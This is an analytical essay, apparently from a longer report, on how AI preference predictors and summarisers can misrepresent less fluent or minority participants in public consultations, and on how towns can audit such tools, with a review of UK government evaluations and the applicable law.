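### How a predictor can reverse an election

Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that misreadings by the preference predictor could favour more articulate participants. They argue that a fair predictor must be equally accurate for everyone, and they see a particular risk for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or another language.

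Suppose 100 residents are choosing between two statements. Forty fluent writers prefer A, and sixty less fluent writers prefer B. The predictor correctly identifies the preferences of 90 percent of the fluent writers and 60 percent of the others. It therefore counts 36 votes for A from fluent writers and another 24 from less fluent writers who prefer B. A wins by 60 votes to 40, although B should have won by the same margin.

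The predictor is correct for 72 of the 100 residents. If it had been correct for 72 percent of each group, B would have won with about 54 votes. The table shows two more cases.

| Accuracy for 40 fluent writers | Accuracy for 60 less fluent writers | Average accuracy | Expected votes for A | Expected votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 72% | 60 | 40 |
| 72% | 72% | 72% | 45.6 | 54.4 |
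| 100% | 60% | 76% | 64 | 36 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 48 | 52 |

Average accuracy is the wrong test because it can rise while the result gets worse, as it does in the third row, where the predictor improves for fluent writers. In the last row, the predictor is less accurate than in any other case, yet B wins.

If the predictor does better than chance and is equally accurate for both groups, its errors shrink the real margin without changing its direction, just as they shrink real differences in a classifier's counts. Unequal accuracy can reverse the margin. If the predictor still predicts 90 percent of the fluent writers correctly, it must predict at least 77 percent of the others correctly for B to be expected to win.

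A larger consultation would make this worse, because unequal errors don't cancel out. With 1,000 residents, a predictor with the accuracies in the first row would choose A almost every time. If the predictor were 72 percent accurate for everyone, its random errors would tend to cancel out as the number of residents grew. It would choose A about one time in seven with 100 residents and almost never with 1,000.

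These numbers are invented, and the real Habermas Machine may do much better. It performed about as well with a sample chosen to represent the British population as with people from a crowd-sourcing platform, but Tessler and colleagues say it still needs targeted tests on different groups. The real vote in step 5 also offers some protection, but a town would lose that protection if it used only the predictions to save residents time.

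### Which opinions summaries leave out

A simpler approach is to give a language model all the comments and ask for a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, from tipping to refugee policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then judged summaries of other people's opinions, partly on how well the summaries reflected their own view. The researchers used these judgments to train a scoring model, which then rated summaries by 18 language models from 0 to 1.

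The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented people who said yes less well than the others. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. A gap of 0.08 is roughly 0.6 of a point out of five on the human judges' scale, and slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

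The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. Summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, while randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap. Fewer than one in ten of the opinions in the two minority groups belonged to both, so most people who felt outnumbered did not express unusual opinions.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that summaries overlook the first group because these people express their opinions with "less confidence or clarity". If that were true, it would be direct evidence of articulacy bias in summaries. But the paper only compares example comments and doesn't test the explanation. One example is from a person who isn't sure whether tariffs will help and wants more data. Another is from someone who feels alone and values AI as a place to talk about trauma without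 judgment. The first writer is undecided and the second describes something painful, but both write clearly.

A proper test would rewrite texts to sound more hesitant while keeping their content the same, then check whether new summaries leave out more of that content. People would need to judge the results, because an automatic scorer may also have trouble with unclear opinions. If it missed a writer's point in her text, it could give a low score to a summary that included that point. The DeliberationBank scorer agreed with people better than general language models did, but its correlation with their individual judgments was only about 0.48.

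### Speaking order and language

Research on parliaments shows that a summary can neglect people for reasons unrelated to how well they express themselves. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model then read each summary and reconstructed what every speaker had said. A close match to the original speech meant that the summary had represented that speaker well. Human experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96 percent accurate.

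The summaries represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. Two Claude models favoured people who spoke early, while two smaller models favoured those near the end and often left out the middle altogether. GPT-5 showed the least bias. A consultation that sorts its comments by date, or puts typed comments before transcripts, could disadvantage whole groups of residents in the same way. But DeliberationBank found no consistent effect of order in lists of up to 1,000 short opinions, so the length of the speeches may have contributed.

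Summaries also represented speeches in languages other than English less faithfully, especially languages with little text online. Members of a parliament are practised speakers, and they were mostly using their own languages, so a lack of fluency can't explain the difference. If a town invites comments in any language, a summary may likewise represent a resident who writes eloquently in Tigrinya less faithfully than a neighbour who writes in Dutch.

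Official English translations didn't remove the gap. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations may have lost some of the meaning, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. Their measure of similarity may also be less reliable for rarer languages. Left-of-centre parties also did better than others. In the life-story research, Subbiah and colleagues found that one model's summaries matched the meaning of Black men's interviews less closely than that of other people's.

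Summarising each speech separately, under headings such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then combining the summaries greatly reduced the effect of speaking order but did little to reduce the effect of language. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention didn't help.

### Whether longer comments get more space

If forty fluent residents write 100 words each and sixty others write 20, the forty supply 77 percent of the text the model reads. A summary that allotted space in proportion to text would give them nearly twice the space their numbers justify. It isn't clear whether summaries do this, because no published study seems to have compared the space that long and short comments get in the same summary of a consultation.

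The closest evidence comes from *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), in which language models summarised sets of news articles. Their summaries of longer inputs were slightly less consistent with the facts, by 0.04 to 0.06 on one automatic measure. This result concerns accuracy, not which contributors get space in the summary, and even the shortest category of input ran to 1,200 words.

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, measure how evenly summaries cover different groups. For each text, they estimate the probability that it supports each sentence of the summary and average the results. They then compare each group's average with the average for all texts. Training three small models to produce summaries with smaller gaps reduced the imbalance across many summaries by more than 60 percent without a loss of quality.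 Asking for fairness in the prompt also reduced it, but one model's summaries became much worse.

They grouped reviews and tweets by sentiment, ideology and stance. An analyst could instead group comments by length or first language, but short comments might then seem neglected even in a balanced summary. This is because the measure splits a long text into pieces and uses whichever piece best supports a summary sentence, so longer texts have more chances to score well. She could reduce the problem by comparing short comments with single sentences from the long ones.

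### Choosing people's own statements

An organiser can use participants' votes to select a few of the statements they wrote, instead of having a model write a new one. This avoids the distortion that a model's rewriting can introduce, and it shows readers how people actually express themselves. *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (2020) argues that leaving a dialect out of such a selection can give readers a false picture of the community and reinforce stereotypes.

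The voting rule matters because if 100 people vote and the five most popular statements win, a majority can fill all five places. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, includes a guarantee called justified representation. With *n* people and *k* places, if at least *n*/*k* people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of a statement on the final list.

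With 100 people and five places, *n*/*k* is 20. If the sixty less fluent residents all approve of one statement, at most 19 of them can end up with nothing they like on the list, because the rule protects any 20 people who approve of the same statement. But a single popular statement could satisfy the rule for all sixty, leaving the other four places for the fluent writers' concerns. A stricter version therefore requires each chosen statement to represent about the same number of people, in this case 20.

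*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared rules for choosing which statements to list, using American discussions about the right to protest. On the most divisive questions, choosing the most-approved statements left about as many people with no statement they approved of as choosing at random, and sometimes more. The proportional rules left out far fewer people when the list was very short. The paper's own rule, which also avoids near-duplicates, did best with two or three statements, but no method was always best with longer lists.

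Participants in those discussions voted on only a few statements each, and a model predicted the rest of their votes. That could reintroduce articulacy bias, since the model relied partly on the wording of the statements. But Hafid and colleagues got similar results with a British dataset in which people had cast all the votes. They haven't yet tried the rules in a live discussion.

This is the most promising remedy for silent participants, provided that the organiser has also collected statements from people who wouldn't normally write any.

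Organisers can also apply proportional rules to statements that a language model writes. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), a model wrote five statements about abortion, each meant to represent a fifth of Americans. The researchers matched 100 new participants to the statements, 20 to each. Participants rated their assigned statements higher than those from a comparison list, although that list also did well. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) also makes the space an opinion gets reflect how many people hold it, which would prevent forty long comments from crowding out sixty short ones. But both methods use a model to estimate what people would approve of, and if the estimate is wrong for someone, her share of the representation goes to views she doesn't hold.

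### Carrying uncertainty into the election

Tessler and colleagues suggest that when a predictor is uncertain about someone, it could report probabilities instead of a single best guess, and the election could take them into account. They also suggest voting rules that a few errors can't easily sway. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which uses language models to imitate voters in American presidential elections, explains one advantage of using probabilities. If a model's estimate that someone will vote for a candidate rises from 20 to 45 percent, a count of best guesses doesn't change, but once the estimate passes 50 percent, the count changes by a whole vote. Adding up the probabilities avoids this jump.

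B would still lose, though. Suppose the predictor assigns a 90 percent probability to its guess for each fluent writer and 60 percent for each of the others, and is right that often. Adding up the probabilities gives A 61.6 votes and B 38.4, so A's lead grows slightly. Each less fluent writer's vote is now split almost evenly between A and B, while each fluent writer's vote still goes mostly to one side. Giving less weight to uncertain predictions therefore gives less weight to the people whose votes the predictor guesses least accurately.

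A voting rule that resists a few errors wouldn't help either, because the predictor is wrong about 24 of the 60. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can't fully correct a biased predictor.

Uncertainty is more useful for deciding whom to ask. In the example, each less fluent writer who casts a real vote adds 0.4 votes to B's expected total, so asking 26 of them would put B narrowly ahead. Asking the fluent writers would increase A's lead. If the town can't ask anyone, it should report that the result is too uncertain to call.

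### Letting people correct their predicted rankings

Tessler and colleagues also propose showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can fix mistakes, and having the system ask a clarifying question when it is uncertain. Correcting a ranking is much easier than correcting a paragraph because it takes no writing, although people still have to read the statements.

If correcting a ranking is optional, the bias could grow. In the example, 11 corrections from the 24 misread residents would be enough for B to win. But if those residents made corrections as rarely as Habermolt's users did, only about two would. If all four misread fluent writers meanwhile corrected theirs, A would have 62 votes instead of 60. The comparison is rough, but a town would be wise to ask every resident to confirm their ranking and not treat silence as approval.

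There is a little evidence that a longer conversation improves predictions. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people talked through their reasons with a system that then predicted their judgments on moral dilemmas. It was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a simpler system. The experiment had only nine participants, and the conversation took 18 minutes on average. People who dislike writing may not want to spend that long typing.

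### Tracing each claim to its contributors

A summary is easier to challenge if each claim links to the comments behind it. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes such a system, which extracts evidence from the 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation on online consumer protection and presents it on a dashboard. An official who reads that residents want local control could open the linked comments and check whether "We can do it ourselves" is among them.

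Zaghouani (2026) proposes a more demanding check in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. Software finds the comments that resemble a clause of the summary, removes them, and generates the summary again. If the clause disappears, those comments probably caused it. Participants could look up what their comment had influenced and challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and people from under-represented groups could make more challenges than others.

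Zaghouani hasn't yet tested this design. Removing one comment won't change the summary if twenty others make the same point, so the software should also remove similar comments together. Language models can write a different summary each time, so the software should compare several summaries written with those comments to several written without them. It may also fail to link a short comment to the summary because nothing in the summary resembles it closely enough.

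Tracing also works better for finding false claims than for finding omissions. An official who follows the links will see where every claim came from, but she won't see the comments that have no links. The system should list those comments separately so that somebody can read them before the town publishes the summary.

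## Auditing a system before relying on it

Reading the comments a summary left out will catch some omissions, but it won't show whether the system misjudged the residents it included. To check that, a town has to compare the values the system inferred with what those residents actually value, separately for fluent and hesitant writers. A council could run both checks, and a regulator could ask to see the results.

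1. Write down how the town will use the results and how large a gap between groups it would accept.
2. Choose a sample with extra silent participants, second-language writers and people with little education.
3. Find out what these people value in a way that doesn't depend on their writing.
4. Run the system on what they originally submitted, and compare its accuracy for each group.
5. Rewrite some of their comments in other styles and run the system again.
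6. Correct the system, collect more evidence, report the uncertainty or drop the inference. Publish the results either way.

The acceptable gap depends on what is at stake. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rank public processes by how much power they have, from informing an authority to binding it, and warn against giving more power to a process that isn't representative. By the same reasoning, a town can tolerate larger errors in a ranking that informs a discussion paper than in one that decides which energy plan wins. The town should set the limit before it sees any results. Priest chose the bounds for a negligible gap afterwards, so treated them only as rough benchmarks.

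### Choosing whom to test

Text length is already in the data, but the town has to ask about education and first language. It should explain that the answers help check the system and are optional. Helpers should also invite people by phone or in person, because a letter would miss some of the residents the audit is about.

A purely random sample would include too few people from small groups. In the Dutch survey, 200 randomly chosen participants would include about 73 who wrote nothing, but perhaps only a handful who grew up speaking Arabic. It is better to choose a fixed number from each group and then weight each group's results by its real size. If half the sample wrote nothing, and the system is right about 60 percent of them and 80 percent of the writers, the plain average is 70 percent. Since people who wrote nothing made up 36 percent of the Dutch survey, the weighted average would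 be 73 percent.

### Learning what people value without their writing

For most people, a spoken interview is the best reference. The interviewer speaks the resident's first language, hasn't seen the system's results, and asks what mattered to her when she chose a policy. The resident then ranks five cards, one for each value. She can say that two are equal or that she doesn't know. Some people find it as hard to explain themselves aloud as on paper, so the town should give more weight to their cards than to the conversation.

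A questionnaire read aloud requires even less talking. Pictures could replace some of the text, as in the picture-based survey of Schwartz's values that the psychologist Anna Döring and her colleagues developed for children. A town would have to test its own pictures on adults, because a drawing of a family at dinner might suggest tradition to one person and security to another. Value questionnaires leave out context, so a mismatch between a resident's answers and the system's inferences doesn't always mean the system was wrong. A resident may care about tradition but not consider it when choosing an energy plan.

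Any of these references can be wrong too. If the system orders a pair of values correctly with probability *a*, the reference does so with probability *r*, and their errors are independent, the two will agree with probability

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

Suppose the system is right 80 percent of the time for everyone, but the reference is right 90 percent of the time for fluent writers and 75 percent for hesitant ones. Measured accuracy would be 74 percent for the fluent writers and 65 percent for the hesitant ones, a gap of 9 points that comes entirely from the reference. To detect this, the interviewer can ask some people in each group again a few weeks later. If mistakes in the two interviews are independent, the fluent writers in this example would give the same order 82 percent of the time and the hesitant writers only 63 percent.

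### Showing people a wrong ranking

The easiest way to get a reference ranking is to show residents the ranking the system inferred and let them correct it. But people may accept whatever they see, as most of Habermolt's users apparently did. A town can measure this by including a ranking it knows is wrong.

The second interview is a good time to do this. The interviewer picks at random between the system's ranking and a copy of the resident's own card ranking with two values swapped, reads it out, and asks whether it is right. Afterwards she tells the resident about any deliberate mistake and records the correct order. The consent form should warn everyone that some rankings contain mistakes.

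Let *A* be the share of people who accept the system's ranking and *w* the share who accept the deliberately wrong one. If everyone accepts a ranking that is correct, the share of the system's rankings that are correct is

(A − w) / (1 − w)

| | Fluent writers | Hesitant writers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the system's ranking | 90% | 90% |
| Accept the deliberately wrong ranking | 50% | 80% |
| Share of the system's rankings that are correct | 80% | 50% |

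In this invented example, both groups seem equally satisfied, although the system is right about far fewer of the hesitant writers. The calculation assumes that the deliberate mistakes are as easy to notice as the system's own. If the system's mistakes are subtler, people will accept more of them, and its real accuracy will be lower than the table suggests.

### Four measures

Accuracy by group is the share of each group's cases in which the system agrees with the reference. It can mislead on its own, because a system can look accurate by giving no answer in hard cases. So the town should also report how many people in each group got no estimate or a default. Jitske's ranking would count as a default, because it came from her points and other people's reasons.

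Suppose a system has to work out whether each person puts self-determination above cost, and the town tests 100 people from each group.

| | Fluent writers | Hesitant writers |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate, or a default | 5 | 60 |
| Correct estimate | 76 | 32 |
| Wrong estimate | 19 | 8 |
| Accuracy where there is an estimate | 80% | 80% |
| Correct estimates among everyone tested | 76% | 32% |

Coverage is the share of people whose main concern appears in the final summary. To measure it, the town takes each person's main concern from her interview. Readers who don't know which group she belongs to then check whether the summary includes it. A summary can't include everything, so it's fairest to compare concerns that similar numbers of people hold. If 30 fluent writers worry about the view and 30 hesitant writers worry about upfront costs, a summary that mentions only the view has a coverage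 problem.

The last measure is how much results change under matched rewrites. Language models sometimes give different answers to identical text, so the town needs a baseline. Priest reran 1,000 texts unchanged and compared two separate rewrites in the same style before attributing differences to style. A town could do the same and subtract the changes between same-style rewrites from the changes between different styles. Priest's results suggest that it should report the average gap between styles and the rate of individual changes separately.

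The town should also try edits that change the value a comment expresses, such as replacing "We can do it ourselves" with "It'll be cheaper for us," and check that the inferred value changes. If it doesn't, the system's stability across styles shows only that it ignores the comments. The town should also test the people or programs that check whether rewrites keep their meaning. Priest relied on a checker only if it caught at least 80 percent of deliberate changes to the facts.

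### How many people to test

To compare two groups of equal size, a town needs about this many people in each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the system's accuracy for the two groups. The factor 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5 percent chance of finding a gap when there is none and an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the size the formula assumes. For accuracies of 80 and 65 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, which rounds up to 136 people per group.

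| Accuracy for the two groups | People per group, perfect reference | People per group, reference right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 65% | 136 | 234 |
| 80% and 70% | 291 | 512 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,100 | about 2,000 |

Most towns can look for a gap of 15 points but not one of 5. The Dutch survey had only 500 silent participants. With two groups of 136 people and 20 minutes per interview, the interviews alone would take about 90 hours.

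Asking each person about several pairs of values reduces the number of people needed, but the answers aren't independent, because a system that misreads someone on one pair will probably misread them on others. If the correlation between answers from the same person is ρ, then *m* answers provide as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten answers from one person count as about 3.6 independent ones, so about 300 people per group would be enough to detect the 5-point gap with a perfect reference.

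An audit that finds no significant gap between the groups does not rule one out. If the system is right for 80 percent of the people in each group of 136, the true gap could still be nearly 10 points in either direction. The town should publish that range rather than announce that it found no bias.

### What to do with each result

The right response depends on where the error arose. To find out where, someone who knows the resident's language or dialect should compare her comment with both the system's labels and her interview.

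| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The labels don't match what the comment says | Correct the system. For group totals, correct each group's estimate with its own hand-labelled comments, as Yeste and Rosso recommend |
| The labels match the comment, but the interview reveals other values | Collect more evidence, for example by a spoken question or votes on statements |
| One group gets mostly defaults | Report those rankings as unknown and publish the group's share of them |
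| Group averages are similar, but rewording often changes individual results | Report group results only, with their uncertainty |
| The summary leaves out one group's concerns | Add them and check coverage again |
| Accuracy for a group stays close to guessing after more evidence | Drop the inference |
| The range is too wide to judge | Test more people, or report the largest gap the data allow |

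If a town can't infer silent participants' values, it should base its decision on the points, which everybody gave, and present the written reasons as comments from the people who wrote them. Dropping the inference only for the silent participants would let the fluent writers' rankings decide the result, which the audit was supposed to prevent.

An audit's results apply only to the system and setting tested. A new model, a new prompt or a consultation in another language could change the error rates, so the town should repeat at least a small version of the audit after any such change.

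### Privacy and the label "low literacy"

Recording people's education and first language can compromise their privacy. If a village has only one Tigrinya speaker who left school at twelve, a table with both facts identifies her, and it may also show what the system inferred about her politics. The town should keep the audit answers in a separate file, use broad categories, avoid publishing results for very small groups, and delete the link to names when the audit ends. It also has to promise that no other department will see the answers, since a resident may reasonably fear that admitting she has trouble reading will affect her job or benefits.

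Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK has kept in its own version, gives extra protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or philosophical beliefs. It doesn't list education or literacy, but a first language can reveal ethnic origin, and an inferred value ranking may well reveal political opinions. A town that infers values may therefore hold sensitive data before it starts an audit.

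Some people also object that a category such as "low literacy" stigmatises those it describes. It can embarrass people, it groups a migrant engineer with a native speaker who never learned to spell, and officials who see it may take someone's opinions less seriously. These are good reasons to hide the label from the people who read the comments, but I don't think they justify skipping the audit, because a town that doesn't record the category can't find out whether its system fails these residents.

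The town can ask "Was any part of this form hard to fill in?" rather than asking about people's reading ability, so that any fault falls on the form and the system. It can then publish the system's accuracy for people who said yes. It can also group people by how much they wrote, which requires no personal questions. But text length is a poor indicator of education or first language, because people write little for many reasons.

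### What British departments have published

Several British government departments have tested tools that sort consultation responses by theme. These tests come closer to the audit described here than anything else a government seems to have published, though none of them measures how well a tool infers values.

The first live consultation used to test Consult was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, had six reviewers check the themes Consult had assigned. The average F1 score was 0.76, and the reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60 percent of responses. The evaluation didn't break down the results by respondent.

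The most relevant result for hesitant writers concerns responses labelled as giving no clear reason. Consult applied this label 1,086 times and the reviewers 723 times. Reviewers also marked 793 responses as containing something missing from the list of themes, and when they added this mark, they removed the "no reason" label about a third of the time. So in roughly 250 responses, a reviewer found a reason where Consult had found none. Some of these were probably not real misses, because reviewers sometimes used the mark by mistake or to record a negative opinion.

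Consult sorted responses to the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence. The UK government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one, so the F1 scores are a fairer comparison. They were 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and the two groups, and 0.74 between the groups themselves.

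The Independent Water Commission (2025) published respondents' roles and where they lived, but not their education or first language. More than 48,000 of its 50,114 responses came through four campaigns. Policy experts individually analysed the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities sent in their own formats, while Consult helped find themes in the questionnaire answers. This may have been sensible for technical material, but it meant that experts gave the most attention to the organisations best able to write at length.

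Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a much larger test, in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation about disability benefits. Consult's F1 score was 0.816, and two reviewers who checked the same responses scored 0.710 against each other. The reviewers saw Consult's themes before making their own decisions, so its higher score doesn't show that Consult is more consistent than people. If each reviewer independently left those themes alone 73 percent of the time, both would do so only 53 percent of the time. Two reviewers will therefore tend to agree with the themes they were shown more than with each other, even if those themes are no better than their own judgement.

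This was the first live test of Consult to include an equality analysis, and it covered only self-reported disability. The F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who didn't. That is reassuring, but the category combines conditions as different as back pain and dyslexia, so a problem that affected only dyslexic people could go unnoticed in the combined score. Reviewers found a topic missing from the list in 5.8 percent of responses from people who preferred not to say whether they had a disability, compared with 4.4 percent for the others. The difference is small, but it shows why an audit should report results for people who decline to give their details.

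The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) has the only breakdown by education and language. The department took about 1,200 people's written answers to three questions and compared the tool's themes with those chosen by a majority of three annotators, who hadn't seen the tool's work. For the 129 people whose main language wasn't English, the F1 score was 0.01 lower than for the rest, with a standard error of 0.02, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.05 lower to 0.03 higher. Education made no significant difference either.

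This is good evidence against a large gap in assigning themes to responses from people like those in the test, but much weaker evidence about the people most likely to struggle with a consultation. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications, and the department recruited everyone through Prolific, a paid research website that it acknowledges requires some skill with English and technology. Because the annotators read only the texts, the test also couldn't detect concerns that respondents left out.

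| Test | Responses | F1 score | Results by respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | About 2,000 received | 0.76 | None |
| Consult, water sector | 50,114 received | 0.79 and 0.82 | None |
| Consult, disability benefits | 87,738 checked | 0.816 | Disability |
| Transport tool, annotators worked independently | 9,098 checked | 0.75 | Age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language, on three of 11 questions |
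| Transport tool, reviewers saw its answers | 720 checked | 0.93 | None |

The last two rows again suggest that people who see a tool's answer tend to agree with it, although the questions also differed. One live test used responses from Kharkiv residents that government translators had put into English. Anything lost in translation wouldn't have affected the score, because the reviewers checked the English text.

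The Department for Transport also developed a calculator for how many responses officials should read to check that a list of themes is complete. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, it gives a random sample size of 120, assuming that each theme appears in at least 5 percent of responses. This works for common themes. But suppose second-language writers sent 5 percent of the responses, and a tenth of them raise the same concern and no one else does. The concern would appear in 0.5 percent of all responses, and a random sample of 120 would miss it 55 percent of the time. If officials instead read 60 randomly chosen responses from that group, they would miss the concern about once in 500 times.

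The department found that the tool's probabilities didn't help identify its mistakes. They appeared to be close to 100% for every theme the tool assigned, including those reviewers thought were wrong. The department now gives users confidence intervals for how common each theme is. These show random variation between responses, but they wouldn't show that the tool misreads one group.

These checks will matter more as officials read fewer responses themselves. In May 2025 the UK government announced that departments would soon use Consult on major consultations. Officials would not review every response, but they would still check the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes current tests on a small number of live consultations. Local planners are experimenting too. MHCLG Digital's *Stress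 testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a tool that the University of Liverpool built to summarise consultation responses for Greater Cambridge's planning service.

### What the law requires

In Britain, section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 Ed Bridges won an appeal against South Wales Police partly because the force had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. By the same reasoning, a council should check a tool that sorts consultation responses. But the duty covers characteristics such as race, disability, age and sex, not education or literacy. A second-language writer may be protected through her national origin, and a dyslexic resident through disability, but a native speaker who left school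 early may not be protected. Section 1 of the Act, which is in force in Scotland and Wales, comes closer to covering him because it requires public bodies to consider inequality from socio-economic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions.

British courts also require authorities to consider consultation responses conscientiously. In *Moseley* (2014), a case about Haringey council's consultation on council tax support, the Supreme Court endorsed this rule and added that members of the public, especially poorer people, may need a more detailed explanation than a local authority would. Neither point sets a standard for how accurately software must read responses. DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about how officials can use AI and still properly read and consider every response.

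Transparency rules don't fill the gap. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* tells departments to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences a decision-making process. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* makes this mandatory for central departments but only encourages it for councils. Consult's record gives overall agreement rates and a general warning about bias, but no error rates for any group of respondents.

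The EU has a broader ban on discrimination. Article 21 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights includes language and social origin, which describe many of the people in this audit better than the grounds on the British list. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law, so it may not apply to a town's own energy survey. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote but not the analysis of consultation responses, so a tool like Consult would normally fall outside these requirements.

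In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to consider relevant material submitted on a proposed rule, but it sets no standard for reading every group's comments equally well. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and courts have sometimes applied it to language. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, however, private individuals have been able to sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, and a classifier's accidental misreading of second-language writers would rarely qualify.

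The closest thing to an audit requirement is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency could argue that a tool for sorting comments isn't high-impact because it only assists the officials who make the decision.

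None of these rules specifically requires a public body to test accuracy by education or literacy, or to compare a tool's results with anything other than the text. A council can require both in its contract with the supplier. It should also insist on access to the tool's result for each response, since it can't calculate error rates for different groups from a summary.
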